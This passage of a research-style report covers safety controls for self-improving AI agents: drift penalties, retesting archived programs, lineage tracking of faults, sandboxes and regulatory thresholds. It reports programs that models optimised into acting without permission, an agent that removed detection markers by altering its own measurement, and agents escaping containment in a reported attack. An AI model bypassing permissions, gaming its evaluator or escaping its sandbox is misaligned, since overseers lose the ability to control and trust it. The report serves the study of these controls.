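
training objective = task performance − *λ* × drift of the safety features

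A larger *λ* holds the features more tightly in place. Liu, Fu and Ho prove that if the drift stays below *ε*, the average probability of refusing a harmful request changes by at most *C*√*ε*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the model. Halving this limit therefore requires cutting *ε* to a quarter. The researchers intervened on the chosen features to test whether they produce the refusals, which the proof does not establish. They report a strong effect on harmful requests that they had not used to choose the features. They also report that the method preserved refusals better than rewarding safe answers did, with little loss of ability.

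Liu, Fu and Ho compare the protected features to Hox genes, which lay out an animal's body and have changed little in hundreds of millions of years. The comparison is slightly off because Hox genes can mutate and selection protects them only afterward, when the mutants usually die, while the paper's method prevents the change. The method also needs gradients, so it cannot protect an agent that rewrites its own code.

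### Selection

A search can keep only variants that pass a safety test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, tested what happens to this safeguard when conditions change later. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that check permissions, such as permission to use a tool, trying to make them more efficient to run. A separate record showed what each program did. Programs that refused everything did not count as correct.

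Programs could save money by remembering the result of a permission check and repeating the check only when the user's access token changed. This was safe at first, and the programs passed every test. After four generations, the researchers introduced permissions that somebody else could withdraw without changing the token. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 then acted without permission. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to leave permitted work unfinished. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did the original program, which checked permission every time.

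The researchers then ran 48 searches that used the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents and updating the archive. After the change, some searches kept using their recorded scores, while others retested the archive. All then made the same number of edits.

| Scores used after the change | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
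|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded earlier | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Refreshed | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

In every search that kept an unsafe program, the archive already contained a correct one. The search kept the unsafe program because it had a better score from before the change. The Red Queen Gödel Machine deletes old scores when its evaluator changes, which should prevent this failure as long as someone updates the evaluator when conditions change.

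The effect of retesting depends on which programs the search retests. In a related experiment with 72 searches, retesting only the programs chosen for further editing left 22 unsafe programs in use. Retesting the programs about to run left none in use that were unsafe on the original tests, even when the search continued to edit unsafe ones.

A failed test also has to lead to action. Many searches keep the current program if no new one passes, even if the current one has failed as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared this rule with going back to the original program, using the same failed programs and proposed repairs. In 14 cases, the current program and every proposed repair failed the test. Going back to the original restored safety in all 14, while keeping the current program restored it in none. An older program must pass the new tests too, and if none does, the system should pause.

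These controls reduce performance only slightly. With full testing and a tested program to fall back on, the final programs were all correct and still took more than 43% fewer resources to run on average. That figure excludes testing. If testing uses the same resources as 1,000 requests, the savings offset it after about 2,300 requests.

This is the strongest evidence for any of the proposed controls, but the programs were small and the models that edited them never changed. The researchers also knew exactly what had changed and had written new tests for it, whereas in practice somebody has to notice the change first. Even good tests can miss faults. With refreshed scores, five of the 48 programs were still not fully correct on the independent tests, and three of those were unsafe.

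Gong and colleagues add that whoever proposes a change should not have the authority to approve it, and that the system must be unable to replace the approving authority. A second AI evaluator may not be independent, because it may have the same blind spots as the first. None of these studies tested the separation of proposer and approver by itself. It might help, since the agent that removed its detection markers succeeded only because it could change part of the measurement.

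A fixed evaluator can limit performance, as the DeepSWE results showed. Gong and colleagues suggest avoiding some of this loss by letting the evaluator that guides the search change while a separate, fixed one measures safety. Rescoring saved versions of the system with both evaluators then shows whether the system or the evaluator guiding the search has changed.

### Following a fault through the generations

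A faulty change can pass every test when a search accepts it and cause damage later. Gong and colleagues therefore propose checks at four levels. Their running example is the coding agent that saves a workaround for a permission check as a reusable skill. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the checks would work.

| Level | What testers do | In the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Measure the risk of one version | The agent breaks its permissions in 2 of 200 tests, or 1% |
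| Update | Compare versions before and after a change, with the same tests | After it stores the skill, it does so in 14 of 200, a rise of 6 points |
| Trajectory | Follow the risk over many updates | The rate reaches 12%, falls after a repair and rises again |
| Lineage | Trace the skill into other skills, workflows and models | Of nine descendants, three have the fault, four do not, and two are untested |

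To check whether an update caused a 6-point rise, testers can run a second copy of the agent that starts from the same point but cannot store skills. Deleting a faulty skill may not remove the fault, because a workflow or a newly trained model may have inherited it. Gong and colleagues suggest planting a fault on purpose, letting the agent update itself, removing the source and measuring what remains. If the fault rate falls from 7% to 4% instead of 1%, something else still carries the fault. Testing should continue after the repair, in case the fault returns.

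They also propose a measure of whether selection itself favours risky changes:

selection shift = average risk of accepted changes − average risk of proposed changes

In their example, two proposals have harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%, for an average of 20%. A search that always accepts the second has a shift of +10 percentage points. Measuring this shift would help to settle whether selection caused refusals to fall in Shao and colleagues' workflow experiment, which left that question open. Researchers would need to keep and test the rejected candidates, which searches often throw away.

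Small losses make the trajectory check especially important. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a 1% loss of safety per generation adds up to about 40% after 50 generations. Suppose one version follows its permissions 95% of the time and the next 94.05%. Testers would need roughly 9,000 tests on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. After ten such losses, the rate is 85.9%, and about 160 tests each on the first and latest versions are enough. Comparing each version only with its predecessor can therefore take thousands of tests and still miss a slow decline.

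Real declines need not be so steady. In Liu, Fu and Ho's experiment, refusals fell by 15–20 points in the first 200 steps and then levelled off. At a constant rate of loss, they would have fallen by about 11 points in those steps. Testers who waited until the end would have missed the period when stopping could have preserved the most refusals.

Few researchers have tracked how safety changes as agents modify themselves, and most of the results are discouraging. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) finds reports of declining safety in agents that change their models, memories, tools or workflows. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks before it evolved and 55.3% afterwards. The survey also reports that practising only harmless tasks can make later attacks succeed more often. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven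 Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines this by comparing how often attacks succeed before and after agents practise on harmless web and household tasks.

These before-and-after figures do not always show what caused the change. *SEABench* (2026) criticises Shao and colleagues for failing to separate the effects of self-evolution from chance and other factors, and presents a benchmark meant to do so. According to the multimodal survey, nobody yet knows whether a self-improving system can preserve its safety over many rounds without human input. Gong and colleagues' framework does not answer this, since their paper is a survey with no experiments. The framework's main drawback would be that developers have to store old versions and test them repeatedly.

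### Precautions in the laboratory

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents ran under time limits in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach. Researchers confined self-modification to the agents' own code and monitored the changes. The *Hyperagents* experiments also used sandboxes and human oversight.

A sandbox limits where an agent can do harm but does not make the agent itself safe. "Darwin Gödel Machine" warns that selecting for benchmark scores alone could introduce vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour, and that repeated changes could make agents too complicated for people to understand. An agent with such faults could stay inside its sandbox throughout the experiment, then cause harm once deployed.

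The lack of incidents in these experiments is also weak evidence that the sandboxes work, because nothing in the published results suggests that the agents tried to get out. More capable agents have done so, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, the developer did not notice that attack until one of the targets began to track it. Evolutionary search did not produce those agents, but it would rely on the same kind of barrier.

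Sandboxes reduce performance only slightly unless the task needs the open internet. Human oversight is a greater burden. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour would need about 32 hours to read the 9,663 lines of code that the best group-evolved agent gained, and a search produces many other agents to review.

### Thresholds and binding rules

Controls this expensive are unlikely to apply to every experiment, so somebody has to decide when they become necessary. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, began a project on this in August 2026 with a grant of $875,000. It said there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to set risk thresholds and work out who should respond when a system crosses one. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which opens the project's series,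 Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

AI companies have also set their own thresholds. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists safety policies from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those that address the risks of autonomous AI improvement. OpenAI's highest threshold is reached if an AI agent outperforms human research scientists, or if models improve five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. At that pace, an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks.

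*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that nobody can measure this, because OpenAI defines neither a generation of improvement nor "several months". The post proposes instead that development halt when an independent body finds that a model can complete half of the tasks it is given that take a skilled person two months. This threshold would be easier to check, but it measures ability, so it could stop a capable model that plays no part in its own development and miss a weaker system that rewrites itself without supervision.

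Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to a company filing quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity. The essay also cites a METR study, which found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Critics replied that the company had withheld much of the data and that its spending on computing was growing even faster. The essay supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but opposes broader limits on using AI to improve AI, arguing that these would harm economic growth and national security.

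All these thresholds are voluntary, as is the main US framework for managing AI risk, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The National Law Review article notes that this framework relies on people's ability to watch a system and intervene. The article suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which requires firms to name a supervisor for the automated systems they use.

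The European Union's AI Act is binding and comes closer to the subject, because its recital 110 mentions the risk of models that copy themselves or train other models. But a recital only explains the law. The act itself has a more general requirement that developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks.

Any threshold also depends on information that outsiders mostly lack. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, find that the leading developers do not systematically report how much of their research AI performs, how much computing its experiments use, or how many improvements come from its ideas. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, warns in its *Technical primer* (November 2026) that faster AI research could outpace efforts to measure what new systems can do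 and to test safeguards for them.
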